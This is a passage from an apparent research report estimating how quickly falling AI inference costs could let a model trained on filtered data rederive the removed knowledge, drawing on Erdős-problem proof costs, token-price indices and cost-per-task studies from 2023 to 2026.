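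Each model got one attempt per problem, with a limit of 300 dollars and 72 hours. It had to submit its proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which software can verify every step. It had no internet access but could search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none of the problems. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, one for 218 dollars in 15 hours and the other for 247 dollars in 16 hours. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at about 10,000 dollars, based on 300 dollars per attempt and a success rate of 3%.

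They made further attempts with Astra, often on larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at a total cost of more than $220,000.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success, in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 405 and 1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | 47 to 271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | 154 to 249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | 363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | 617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

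The average of 10,000 dollars is a poor guide to the cost of any of these problems. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, at averages of about 160 and 210 dollars. It failed every attempt at 56 others, with two to five attempts at each. Someone who wants the answer to one particular question would pay a few hundred dollars if it resembled problem 74, but might spend any amount without success if it resembled one of the 56.

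The roughly 200,000 dollars spent beyond the main run added only the solutions to problems 548 and 571, at about 100,000 dollars each. Problem 1 is not counted because Astra had already disproved it during the main run, though at 405 dollars, which was over the limit. The price per new solution is somewhat overstated, because part of the money went on solving the easier problems again.

The failures do not show that the other problems are out of reach. After three failures on one problem, an evaluator can rule out only success rates above 63% with 95% confidence. Epoch AI's benchmark page, also called *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many through a single release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. So at least a dozen problems that Astra had not solved in Epoch's tests had solutions within about two months. Solutions from outside Epoch did not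 have to stay within its budget, so they show that an answer could be derived but not how much it cost.

In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. The tasks tested usefulness at work more broadly, so the result provides little evidence about how well models can derive missing knowledge.

Filtered knowledge might cost more or less to derive than these theorems. Bloom deliberately picked hard problems that mathematicians had already spent years on, while some filtered facts may follow in a few steps from textbook material. Requiring proofs in Lean also raises the cost of the theorems. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the formal library lacked a result that the 18-page version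 could cite.

On the other hand, a model can use Lean to check immediately, and at almost no cost, whether a proof is correct, but it has no such check for empirical claims.

The models also received a precise statement to prove or disprove. Adamczewski and Bloom note that in much of mathematics, finding the right question is harder than answering it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, makes a similar observation in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (2026). After OpenAI announced those results, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable reproduced one of them in their ordinary chat interfaces. They could apparently have done so earlier, but nobody had given them the right problem. A user who knows exactly which fact is missing can likewise ask a model a precise question, whereas a novice may not know what to ask.

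The mathematical results show that models can derive more than minor variations on what they have read. Quanta Magazine reported in August 2026 on an AI solution to an Erdős problem that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to it before. Deriving filtered knowledge would often require the same skill of combining facts from different fields that no single document brings together.

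### The missing experiment

None of this shows how much it would cost to derive what a filter removed. Measuring that would take the experiment outlined in the previous section, with a large filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one. The filter could remove the acoustics of musical instruments, a harmless subject that includes derivable, measured and arbitrary facts. The pitch of an organ pipe of a given length follows from general physics, how strongly a particular wood damps vibrations has to be measured, and the year a workshop opened is arbitrary. Specialists would sort the questions into these groups before anyone ran the models, so that nobody could label a question underivable just because the model had failed it.

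Each model would then answer every question many times at budgets of, say, 1,000 tokens, 10,000 tokens and so on up to a billion. Plotting the share of correct answers against the budget would give one curve for each model and group of questions. Suppose the unfiltered model answers half the physics questions correctly with 1,000 tokens and the filtered one needs 10 million to do the same. At 10 dollars per million tokens, each attempt costs 1 cent with the unfiltered model and 100 dollars with the filtered one. Because half the attempts succeed, the average cost per correct answer is twice that, or 2 cents and 200 dollars. A tenfold fall in the token price would leave the ratio between these costs at 10,000 but reduce the filtered model's cost per correct answer to 20 dollars, and a user with a limited budget cares about the dollar cost.

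For the arbitrary facts, the filtered model's curve should stay near chance at every budget. A slow rise would suggest the model was recovering traces the filter had missed. For the physics questions, a flat curve would be harder to interpret, because the model might start answering correctly just beyond the largest budget tested.

Short questions with no room for reasoning would show what the filtered model can already recall. If the team teaches the two models to reason using worked examples from a stronger model, it must keep the removed subject out of those examples, or distillation may put it back. The team would already know the correct answers, so it could grade the models' answers cheaply. It would have to add separately what a real user would pay to check them.

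Parts of this experiment have been done. Several teams have trained the necessary pairs of models, though only small ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues varied both the training data and the reasoning effort, but they tested only three levels of effort and did not remove a subject from pretraining. A historical model large enough to reason well could serve as the filtered half of a pair, if its developers could keep later text out of its training data.

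The curves would also distinguish the effect of cheaper tokens from the effect of a better model. Cheaper tokens let a user with a fixed budget move further along an existing curve, while a better model has a different curve. With the same 300 dollars per problem, GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of the Erdős problems and Astra solved two, even though Astra's tokens cost about twice as much. For facts that follow from principles, either change can make a derivation affordable, so a forecast based only on the price of today's models would overestimate how long a filter stays effective.

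## Price records: how fast a token of constant quality gets cheaper

Providers publish their prices, so the price of a token is the best-documented part of what a derivation costs. Researchers' estimates of how fast it falls range from a factor of 1.07 to a factor of 900 per year. At a factor of 40, a price drops to a tenth in about seven and a half months, while at 1.7 the same drop takes more than four years.

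Price declines are hard to measure because the models on sale keep changing. Providers seldom cut an existing model's price by much. Instead, they release a new model that does more for about the same price, or a small one that matches last year's best model at a far lower price. Comparing one model's price across two years misses these improvements, and comparing average prices mixes expensive, capable models with cheap, weak ones.

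### The cheapest model above a fixed score

The threshold method uses a test score to hold quality constant. A researcher picks a benchmark and a score, finds the cheapest model that reaches that score, and records a new price whenever a cheaper model reaches it. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks, setting each threshold at a well-known model's score.

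For example, the original GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. These models successively lowered the price of a score at least that high:

| Date | Model | Score | Dollars per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | 37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | 6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | 0.50 |
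| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | 0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | 0.12 |

The price fell about 310-fold in 21 months, or by a factor of about 27 a year. But that figure uses only the first and last models. Cottier and colleagues instead fitted a straight line to the logarithms of all six prices. Their line falls from $53.03 to $0.08, or by a factor of 40 a year.

Nearly all of the fall came in the first 14 months. Over the next seven, the price went from 13 cents to 12, although Phi 4 was a much better model than Gemini 1.5 Flash on this test. A threshold series does not measure how far a model exceeds the threshold.

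The measured rate of price decline depends heavily on the test used. In the trends that Cottier and colleagues fitted, the price of GPT-4's level of performance falls each year by a factor of about 16 on MMLU, 37 on the programming test HumanEval, 40 on GPQA Diamond, and 75 on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Across all levels and tests, the annual factor ranges from 9, for GPT-3.5 Turbo's level on HumanEval over 18 months, to 900, for GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond. In that last case, the price fell about 60-fold in seven months, from 7.50 dollars to 12 cents, so the factor of 900 assumes that the fitted trend continues for a full year. Cottier and colleagues doubted that the fastest falls, which were also the most recent, would persist.

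*Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024) had already used the same method on MMLU. The price of the cheapest model scoring at least 42 fell from 60 dollars per million tokens in November 2021 to 6 cents three years later, a factor of 10 a year. Appenzeller wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a stake in the success of AI companies, but the result is close to the factor of about 12 that Epoch's data give for a similar score on the same test. Both series use many of the same published prices, so their agreement is mostly a check on the arithmetic.

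### The whole market at constant capability

The hedonic method uses all the models on sale, not just the cheapest. Economists developed it for products such as computers, relating their prices to clock speed, memory and disk size. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applies it to language models, using a single number for each model's capability, estimated from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. Zhu recovered past prices from archived web pages. The figures here come from the paper's November 2026 revision.

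The regression has this form:

log(price) = constant + β × capability + effect of the month

The coefficient β measures how much more buyers pay for a more capable model. The month effects track how the price changes when capability stays the same. Suppose the average model costs 2 dollars per million tokens and a model one step more capable costs 4. A year later, the average model on sale is one step more capable but still costs 2 dollars. The price at constant quality has halved, from 4 dollars to 2, even though the average price has not changed.

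Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year, but the models became so much more capable that the price at constant quality fell by about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7. In natural logarithms, the fall is 0.51 a year, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.89, or annual factors of 1.1 to 2.4.

Zhu also tracked each model's own price from month to month, as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics does for individual software products. By this measure, prices fell by only about 7% a year. For language models, this method misses most of the decline, which comes from new models. Half of the fall in Zhu's index occurred in February and September 2025, when models including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano first appeared in the data.

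From January to July 2026, the index rose by 0.05, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28. Even a fall of 0.19 in seven months would be only 0.33 a year, slower than the average for the whole period. This may just be a pause, since two months of steep falls can account for half of an 18-month decline. Zhu cautions against using the average rate as a forecast.

The first version of the paper reported a faster fall, 0.73 a year up to August 2026. Zhu had taken the August prices from live web pages and all earlier ones from archives, and the drop in August turned out to reflect the change of source. For the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median price change was zero. The new version therefore stops in July. It also withdraws the first version's finding on the price per completed task, because Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses,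 from the summer of 2026, and had applied it to all the earlier months.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

Part of the gap comes from comparing the cheapest supplier with the whole market. Zhu cites an OECD price index that fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or by a factor of 2.4 a year. Over almost the same months, the price of matching GPT-4 on science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. The comparison is rough because the index also covers models for media other than text, but a large gap is to be expected when a few suppliers cut their prices much faster than the rest.

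This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest models. The logarithm of the lowest price fell by 0.46 a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and by 0.84 a year among those above the 75th percentile. The second figure could be anywhere from 0.22 to 1.45 because the models' capability is uncertain.

| Series | Period | What it follows | Annual factor |
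|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | 2021 to early 2025 | Cheapest model above a score | 9 to 900 |
| Appenzeller | 2021 to 2024 | Cheapest model above a score | 10 |
| OECD | March 2023 to January 2025 | Whole market | 2.4 |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Cheapest model above the median | 1.6 |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Cheapest model above the 75th percentile | 2.3 |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Whole market | 1.7 |
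| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Each model's own price | 1.07 |

In the earlier period, prices fell far faster for the cheapest models than for the market as a whole, but in the later period the two rates were about the same. So the decline probably slowed at the cheap end, where it had been fastest.

The thresholds also differ. Cottier and colleagues usually start a series when a leading model reaches a new level at a high price, which is when the price has furthest to fall. In January 2025, 14 models were above Zhu's lower threshold and seven above the higher one, so providers were already competing at those levels. A capability that only one expensive model has today could still get cheaper much faster than Zhu's figures suggest.

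Contamination affects both methods. If a model has seen a benchmark's questions during training, its score overstates its ability. In a threshold series, a cheap model can then pass without the ability the threshold is meant to indicate, so the price of that ability seems to fall faster than it does. Appenzeller acknowledges this risk. Zhu tested nine of the benchmarks that tie the capability scale together and found that six behaved differently for models released in different years, as they would if questions had leaked. Leaving out the six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it shrank the price differences associated with differences in capability. The rate of decline fell from between 0.51 and 0.89 a year, depending on which of three ways Zhu treated errors in the capability estimates, to between 0.34 and 0.38. For two of the three, the interval now included no decline.

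Contamination is not certain, since models from different years also differ in other ways. But it would matter for filtered knowledge, because a model that has only memorised the answers to a science test does not help someone who needs a model to derive a fact.

Zhu estimated a faster fall in one check. For 56 models with recorded use on the marketplace OpenRouter in 2025, the price at constant quality fell by a factor of 7 a year, or 21 when Zhu gave more weight to models that processed more tokens. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the weighted figure runs from about 5 to 58. Still, the result suggests that buyers who choose their models carefully do better than an unweighted average of everything on sale.

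### Prices by tier

In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) sorted 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 into three tiers and fitted a curve of steady percentage decline to each tier. The half-life is the time the fitted price takes to halve, and R² is the share of the variation in prices that the curve accounts for.

| Tier | Dollars per million input tokens | Half-life | Annual factor | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
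| Economy | Below 0.50 | 1.10 years | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| Mid | 0.50 to 5 | 1.55 years | 1.6 | 0.31 |
| Flagship | Above 5 | 3.59 years | 1.2 | 0.03 |

These half-lives are weak evidence about the price of constant quality. The curves fit poorly, and the flagship curve hardly fits at all. Sorting by price also hides some of the decline, because a model that gets cheap enough moves to a lower tier. The tiers are inconsistent too, because Du's example for the mid tier begins with GPT-4 at 30 dollars, six times the stated upper limit.

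Price records show roughly what providers charge for their current budget and top products, and the top price hardly falls. Appenzeller notes that OpenAI's o1, its best model in late 2024, cost 60 dollars per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at launch. A competitor then caught up with DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, which Du reports came out in early 2025 at 55 cents per million input tokens, compared with 15 dollars for o1. If a derivation needs the best model available, its price per token may therefore stay flat for a while and then drop suddenly.

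Du also finds signs of a slowdown. An index that combines price and quality improved about fourfold during 2024, but by only about 4% from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025. The strongest break in Du's price series falls in May 2024, around when GPT-4o came out and the Chinese company DeepSeek started a price war. Price wars lower prices quickly while providers have large margins to cut, but they can't keep lowering prices once those margins are gone.

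### How much comes from better chips

A provider can charge less for a token because its chips have improved, because it needs less computation per token, or because it accepts a smaller profit. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of newly sold AI chips rose by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. If providers passed this entire gain on to customers, token prices would fall by a factor of about 1.5 a year. On a logarithmic scale, that would account for about a tenth of a 40-fold annual fall, but nearly four fifths of the 1.7-fold fall in Zhu's index.

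Chip performance per dollar also improved unevenly, rising by only about 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. Better chips therefore can't explain the steep price falls of 2023 and early 2024.

Du goes further and puts hardware's share of the cost reduction at −0.9%, crediting software and model design with the decline. But Du calculated the software and model design contribution as a residual, the part that the measured inputs could not explain, so it also includes falling profit margins. Appenzeller lists several causes besides chips, including arithmetic with fewer bits per number, smaller models trained on more text, and competition between companies that host open-weight models. Some of these have limits. For example, Appenzeller expected providers to go from 16 bits per number to 4, a step they can't repeat many times.

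Epoch's estimate may understate how much new chips help with long chains of reasoning, because it uses their peak computing speed. Memory and communication between chips also matter when a model has to keep track of a long text. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that includes them. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity of AI chips for agentic inference, in which a model works through a task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity at 8-bit precision grew 2.6-fold.

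*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the total capacity of AI chips grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. Epoch's model gives one Nvidia GB300 chip eight times the inference capacity of the older H200, but a check with the model Kimi K3 found only about half the predicted throughput for the GB300. Epoch expects a gain of about 2.2-fold from the GB300 to Nvidia's next chip, the VR200, so the recent jump is unlikely to be repeated soon.

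These figures measure total capacity, which also grows when companies buy more chips. More capacity lowers prices only if demand grows more slowly. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned of a likely shortage of computing power that would raise the price of access to the best models and push ordinary users towards smaller ones. It also expected those smaller models to quickly match the current best ones. The price of the newest capability could then rise while the price of any fixed level of capability continued to fall.

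### The rate that matters for a derivation

Someone who wants to derive one missing fact only needs the cheapest model that can do it. The threshold method measures the price of that model, while a market average includes many models this user would never buy. But the method's result depends on where the threshold is, and nobody knows how capable a model has to be to derive what a filter removed. GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond is a low threshold, since guessing on the benchmark's four-option questions gets 25%.

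If many providers already offer models that are good enough, Zhu's factors of 1.6 to 2.3 for the cheapest models are the most recent guide. If only the newest and most expensive models are good enough, the price could fall by a factor like the 40 for GPT-4's level once competitors catch up, though most evidence for such rates predates 2025. If no model is good enough yet, there is no price to track.

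The user also has to be willing to switch models. Someone who stays with one model from one provider gets roughly the 7% annual fall in that model's price. Someone who keeps running the same downloaded model gains from better chips and more efficient software, but not from the cheaper models, including distilled ones, that account for most of the decline.

Zhu counts three input tokens for every output token, but this user's model may write much more than it reads if it reasons at length. With equal weights, the annual fall was 0.44 instead of 0.50, in a slightly larger sample of models. The user might also pay less than the list price, because many providers offer discounts for work that can wait. Neither adjustment matters as much as how many tokens the cheaper model uses, because a model at half the price saves nothing if it needs twice as many.

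## Cost records: how fast a finished task gets cheaper

In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at high reasoning effort used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at low effort with about 5 million. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, but its whole run cost about a third as much as o4-mini's. Jean-Stanislas Denain makes this comparison in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026).

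The number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6 but the cost fell only by a factor of 3, so the price per token must have almost tripled. Token prices alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that the task had become more expensive. At that pace, the cost would fall by a factor of about 5 in a year. This is only one pair of models, which Denain picked to illustrate an argument. But FrontierMath problems take long chains of reasoning, as many derivations would, while several of the other cost records rely on much shorter tasks.

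### Fewer tokens for the same result

Reasoning efficiency improves partly because developers train for it. Denain notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models can also do more in a single forward pass (one run through the network, which produces one token), so they may need hardly any text for a step that an older model had to write out.

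Models trained with more compute also score higher at any given token budget, according to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. So a user can't fully make up for a weak model by letting it use more tokens. But models trained with more compute are often larger and cost more per token, which offsets part of the saving from using fewer tokens.

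Users can also try to get more out of the model they have, for instance by taking a majority vote among many answers or asking the model to revise its own work. Erol and colleagues found that the small gains from such methods rarely justified the extra cost, though a technique that takes the token budget into account showed some promise. Most of the savings came from new models. Larger models brought most of the progress on knowledge-heavy questions, and reasoning models did so on complex quantitative ones. A derivation probably draws on both strengths, because the model has to know the surrounding science and then reason from it at length. Further drops in the cost of a derivation therefore depend mostly on what developers release next.

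### The cost of a fixed score

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for Epoch AI with Luke Emberson, estimates how fast the cost of a given level of performance is falling on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Like the threshold method for token prices, it looks for the cheapest way to reach a given score at each point in time. But it counts the cost of answering a question, so a model with cheap tokens has no advantage if it uses too many of them. Since 2023, the cost of a fixed score has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or by a factor of 13 a year.

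The rate at which a finished task gets cheaper varies by subject, though less than it did for token prices. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that costs fell by a factor of 7 to 10 per year for game-based puzzles and 16 to 19 for mathematics.

Roodman and Bye also give an example from GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. OpenAI's o3 could score 75% at an average of 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall. Their starting date of 31 January 2025 is doubtful, because OpenAI released only the smaller o3-mini that day. The full o3 followed in April. With their dates, the cost fell by a factor of a little over 80 a year. With the April date, the annual factor would be well above 100.

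These figures are costs per question asked, but users care about the cost per correct answer. At a score of 75%, a correct answer costs a third more than a question, so the cost per correct answer fell from 40 cents to about 0.05 cents. Both costs fell at the same rate because the score was held fixed.

That is a drawback when the success rate starts very low. Suppose the best model completes a derivation once in 100 attempts, and its successor completes it once in ten at the same cost per attempt. The expected cost of a success has fallen to a tenth, but a record of the cheapest way to succeed once in 100 attempts would show no change. For derivations that models can barely do, a fixed-score series may therefore understate how quickly the cost falls.

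A fall of 80-fold or more in a year is far above the 13-fold average but normal for a level of performance that models have only just reached. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached level falls by about 66% a quarter at first, a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls by 32% a quarter, a rate of 4.7-fold a year. If the annual factor shrinks evenly on a logarithmic scale between those two points, the cost drops about 37-fold in the first year and about ninefold in the second.

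Their tentative explanation is that a company can charge a premium for a capability nobody else offers, until competitors and better engineering bring the price down. If so, part of the early price drop reflects shrinking profit margins.

Roodman and Bye believe their numbers are reasonably representative but warn against reading them as exact. The main worry is that developers may tune their models to do well on popular tests, which the report calls "benchmark-maxxing". This would exaggerate the decline, much as leaked questions would. *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, a Hindustan Times opinion piece on the report, argues that this can't explain the whole decline. That is plausible, given that costs fell about a hundredfold in two years, but it leaves open how much of the decline carries over to tasks that no benchmark covers. Developers have good reason not to tune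 their models to derive hazardous knowledge that a filter removed.

Nils Lehr, commenting below Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies make large losses, so investors are covering part of the cost. Adding those losses to the price might make the decline much slower. Users still pay the subsidised price, but a decline that depends on investors' money could stop when that funding ends.

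### A slower estimate, and what drives it

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the cost of a finished task fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year. The team combined archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond; a set of practice papers for the AIME, an American school mathematics competition; and SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems to fix.

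Their regression has this form:

log(cost of running the benchmark) = constant + β₁ × log-odds of the score + β₂ × time

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. The coefficient β₂ shows how fast the cost changes at a constant score. In their main analysis, Gundlach and colleagues left out models that were both worse and more expensive than an earlier one, since a buyer who cares about cost would ignore such models. The table gives annual factors, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

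| Benchmark | Competitive models | Competitive open-weight models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.8 (2.1 to 6.8) |
| AIME practice papers | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) | 7.0 (3.7 to 13.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | – | 1.6 (0.4 to 6.9) |

The software result is nearly useless on its own because it rests on 13 data points and its interval starts below 1, which means costs could be rising. The other two results are firmer, but the upper end of each interval is still almost five times the lower end.

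Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to separate technical progress from competition. Any company can host an open-weight model, so hosts can't charge much more than the computation costs them. Prices for these models fell by a factor of 4.6 to 4.7 a year. The researchers assumed that chip costs fall by 30% a year, and removing that effect left a factor of about 3 for algorithmic progress, which they define broadly to include better training data, distillation and network designs that use only some of the weights for each token. Using Epoch AI's newer estimate for chips gives almost the same result.

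On the mathematics papers, the cost fell 2.5 times faster per year when the sample included proprietary models. Gundlach and colleagues attribute this extra decline to competition. Competition can shrink margins only so far, so the factor of 11.7 is less likely to last than the factor of 3 from algorithms.

These estimates may be lower than Roodman's average of 13 because they use different benchmarks and data that stop in November 2025, before the 2026 models that Roodman could include. The mix of new and old performance levels may matter more. When Gundlach and colleagues sorted models by their GPQA Diamond scores, the cost fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest group and 1.7 in the lowest. Roodman and Bye found a similar pattern, with factors of 75 for new levels and 4.7 for two-year-old ones. The two groups of researchers differ by less than a factor of 3 on the average, but each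 found a difference of 16-fold or more between the fastest and slowest declines. For forecasting the cost of a derivation, how recently models became capable of it therefore matters more than which average is right.

Erol and colleagues, who divide cost by the success rate, also found large differences between tasks. Gundlach and colleagues report that, by this measure, the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, but by a factor of only 3.2 on the harder problems of the 2024 AIME. Here the cost fell more slowly on the harder test, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the differences between tasks.

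The cost fell faster on WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model writes code and improves it over five rounds. From mid-2023 to mid-2025, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months, or fell by a factor of about 64 a year. Other reasonable fits to the same data give annual factors from 33 to 146. Matching GPT-4's score cost about 60 cents a task at the start and about 0.14 cents two years later, a factor of only about 20 a year. The fitted trend is probably steeper because it pools all scores, including recently reached ones whose cost was still dropping quickly. Neighbouring score levels also share most of their models, so the series contains less evidence than it appears to.

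For 2026, Benjamin Dichter estimated a decline of about 30-fold in a year, based on the cost per task on a broad index from Artificial Analysis, which tests and compares models. His post for the consultancy CatalystNeuro, *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, is weaker evidence than the research papers, but it gives no sign that the decline had slowed by August 2026.

### The newest capability gets more expensive

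The cost of the best available score keeps rising, even as the cost of any fixed score falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the top model at the time on their benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. In their hypothetical example, inference gets ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

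Some of the improvement in the best benchmark scores comes from higher spending. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast. Holding cost constant made much less difference in mathematics and software.

For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic made a 75% cut to its charge for storing text that the model will reuse. But a task on Artificial Analysis's index cost $3.69 with the new model, up from $3.14 with Fable 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026). The new model's reasoning and answers cost more.

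In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord looked at longer tasks. He started from a chart by METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. METR defines a task's length as the time a human would need to do it, and a model's time horizon as the length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord divided the cost of a task by its length to get an hourly rate that he could compare with an engineer's wage of about $120 an hour.

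Each model has a task length at which its hourly rate is lowest, which Ord calls the sweet spot. Rates there ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 40 dollars for o3. Beyond the sweet spot, extra spending adds less and less to the time horizon, until it adds almost nothing. Near their limits, Grok 4's rate rose to 13 dollars an hour and o3's to 350 dollars, almost three times the human wage.

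GPT-5 cost about 10 dollars per attempt on tasks that take a human 45 minutes and about 240 dollars on tasks that take two hours. That is about 13 dollars per hour of human work on the shorter tasks and 120 dollars on the longer ones. The longer task took less than three times as much human work but cost about 25 times as much. If half the attempts fail, each completed two-hour task costs about 480 dollars.

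Ord also found that models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly rates, even at their sweet spots. He concludes that METR's trend partly reflects unsustainable growth in spending, and that practical use will lag further and further behind what is possible in principle. He calls the evidence moderate, which seems fair because the chart covers only a few models, and METR's cost estimates for OpenAI's models, which it based on the price of an older one, may be several times too high.

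Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two possible causes of high costs at the frontier. Models may be taking on larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or they may be using more compute relative to what a person would charge for the same task. AI is becoming less competitive with human labour only in the second case. Ord tries to measure this second effect with hourly rates, which correct for task length.

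The cost of hiring an expert also normally limits what someone would spend on tokens to derive filtered knowledge. If an expert could work out the missing fact in a month, the limit is a month of that expert's pay. A person with a hazardous purpose might pay well above that limit, because they may be unable to hire an expert who wouldn't ask questions or refuse.

### Ord and Denain on whether the cost persists

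Ord has also argued that inference will remain a burden because, unlike training, someone has to pay for it again with every task. In Denain's reconstruction, the argument also assumes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, works mainly by enabling models to make use of longer outputs. New abilities would therefore be expensive to use when they first appear.

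Ord supports this with two curves that OpenAI published for its o1 model on AIME problems. Using 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, a developer would need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. Inference would then be the cheaper way to improve results, and users would have to keep buying it.

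Denain doubts the second curve more than the first premise. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, there are few data points, and better training algorithms can make the curve much steeper. In one study he cites, the curve for an improved method had more than twice the slope of the curve for an older one, though at much smaller scale.

Denain accepts that users pay for every task and that a new ability may be expensive at first. His main reply is that Ord's evidence on rising costs came from models that were the best available when they were released. It doesn't show what the same tasks cost a year later, after developers have distilled the large models into smaller ones, shortened the reasoning and moved to better chips. Denain puts the overall decline at very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. If the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model did so for 50,000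 dollars, a tenfold yearly decline would cut the cost to 5,000 dollars after one year and 500 after two.

He also has doubts about his own figure. There may be a size below which a model can't be a capable general agent however it is trained. Distilled models seem more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so benchmark records may exaggerate the decline.

Ord and Denain can both be right, because they are largely describing different things. A company that always wants the best results has to keep paying frontier prices, which are rising, while someone who wants one particular result can wait for it to get cheaper.

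### A derivation that has just become possible

The cost of the newest capability rises because each year's figure is for a harder task. Deriving a particular missing fact is a fixed task, so once any model can do it, the cost should follow the falling series. Rising frontier costs affect only the initial price, so derivations that first become possible in a few years may start out more expensive than those that become possible now.

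The cost of a task also falls fastest just after a model first completes it. GPT-6 Astra's proof of one of the open Erdős problems cost 218 dollars, and that was a starting price. A year later, the same proof would cost about 6 dollars at the 37-fold first-year decline implied by Roodman and Bye's figures, or about 44 dollars at the 5-fold decline from the FrontierMath comparison.

Ord's curves suggest another reason for the early drop besides shrinking margins. A task that has just become possible is near the limit of what the best model can do, where Ord found hourly rates 10 to 100 times those at the sweet spot. When a later model makes the task routine, the user no longer pays that premium. The saving may be smaller than these ratios, because the later model may cost more per hour.

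The steepest rates are less certain to apply to long derivations. The science example in Roodman and Bye's article is a multiple-choice question that cost 30 cents at the start, whereas a derivation may take hours or days of computation. Developers also tune their models to compete on benchmarks, which would do little for knowledge that benchmarks don't cover. An annual factor of 5 to 13 is therefore a more cautious assumption than 37 or 75, even in the first year. The one comparison that involves long reasoning supports the lower end, as do Gundlach and colleagues' results for open-weight models, where falling margins should have little effect on prices. If algorithms kept improving but chips stopped getting cheaper and margins stopped shrinking, the factor would be about 3.

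## Small and open models: how soon cheap systems catch up

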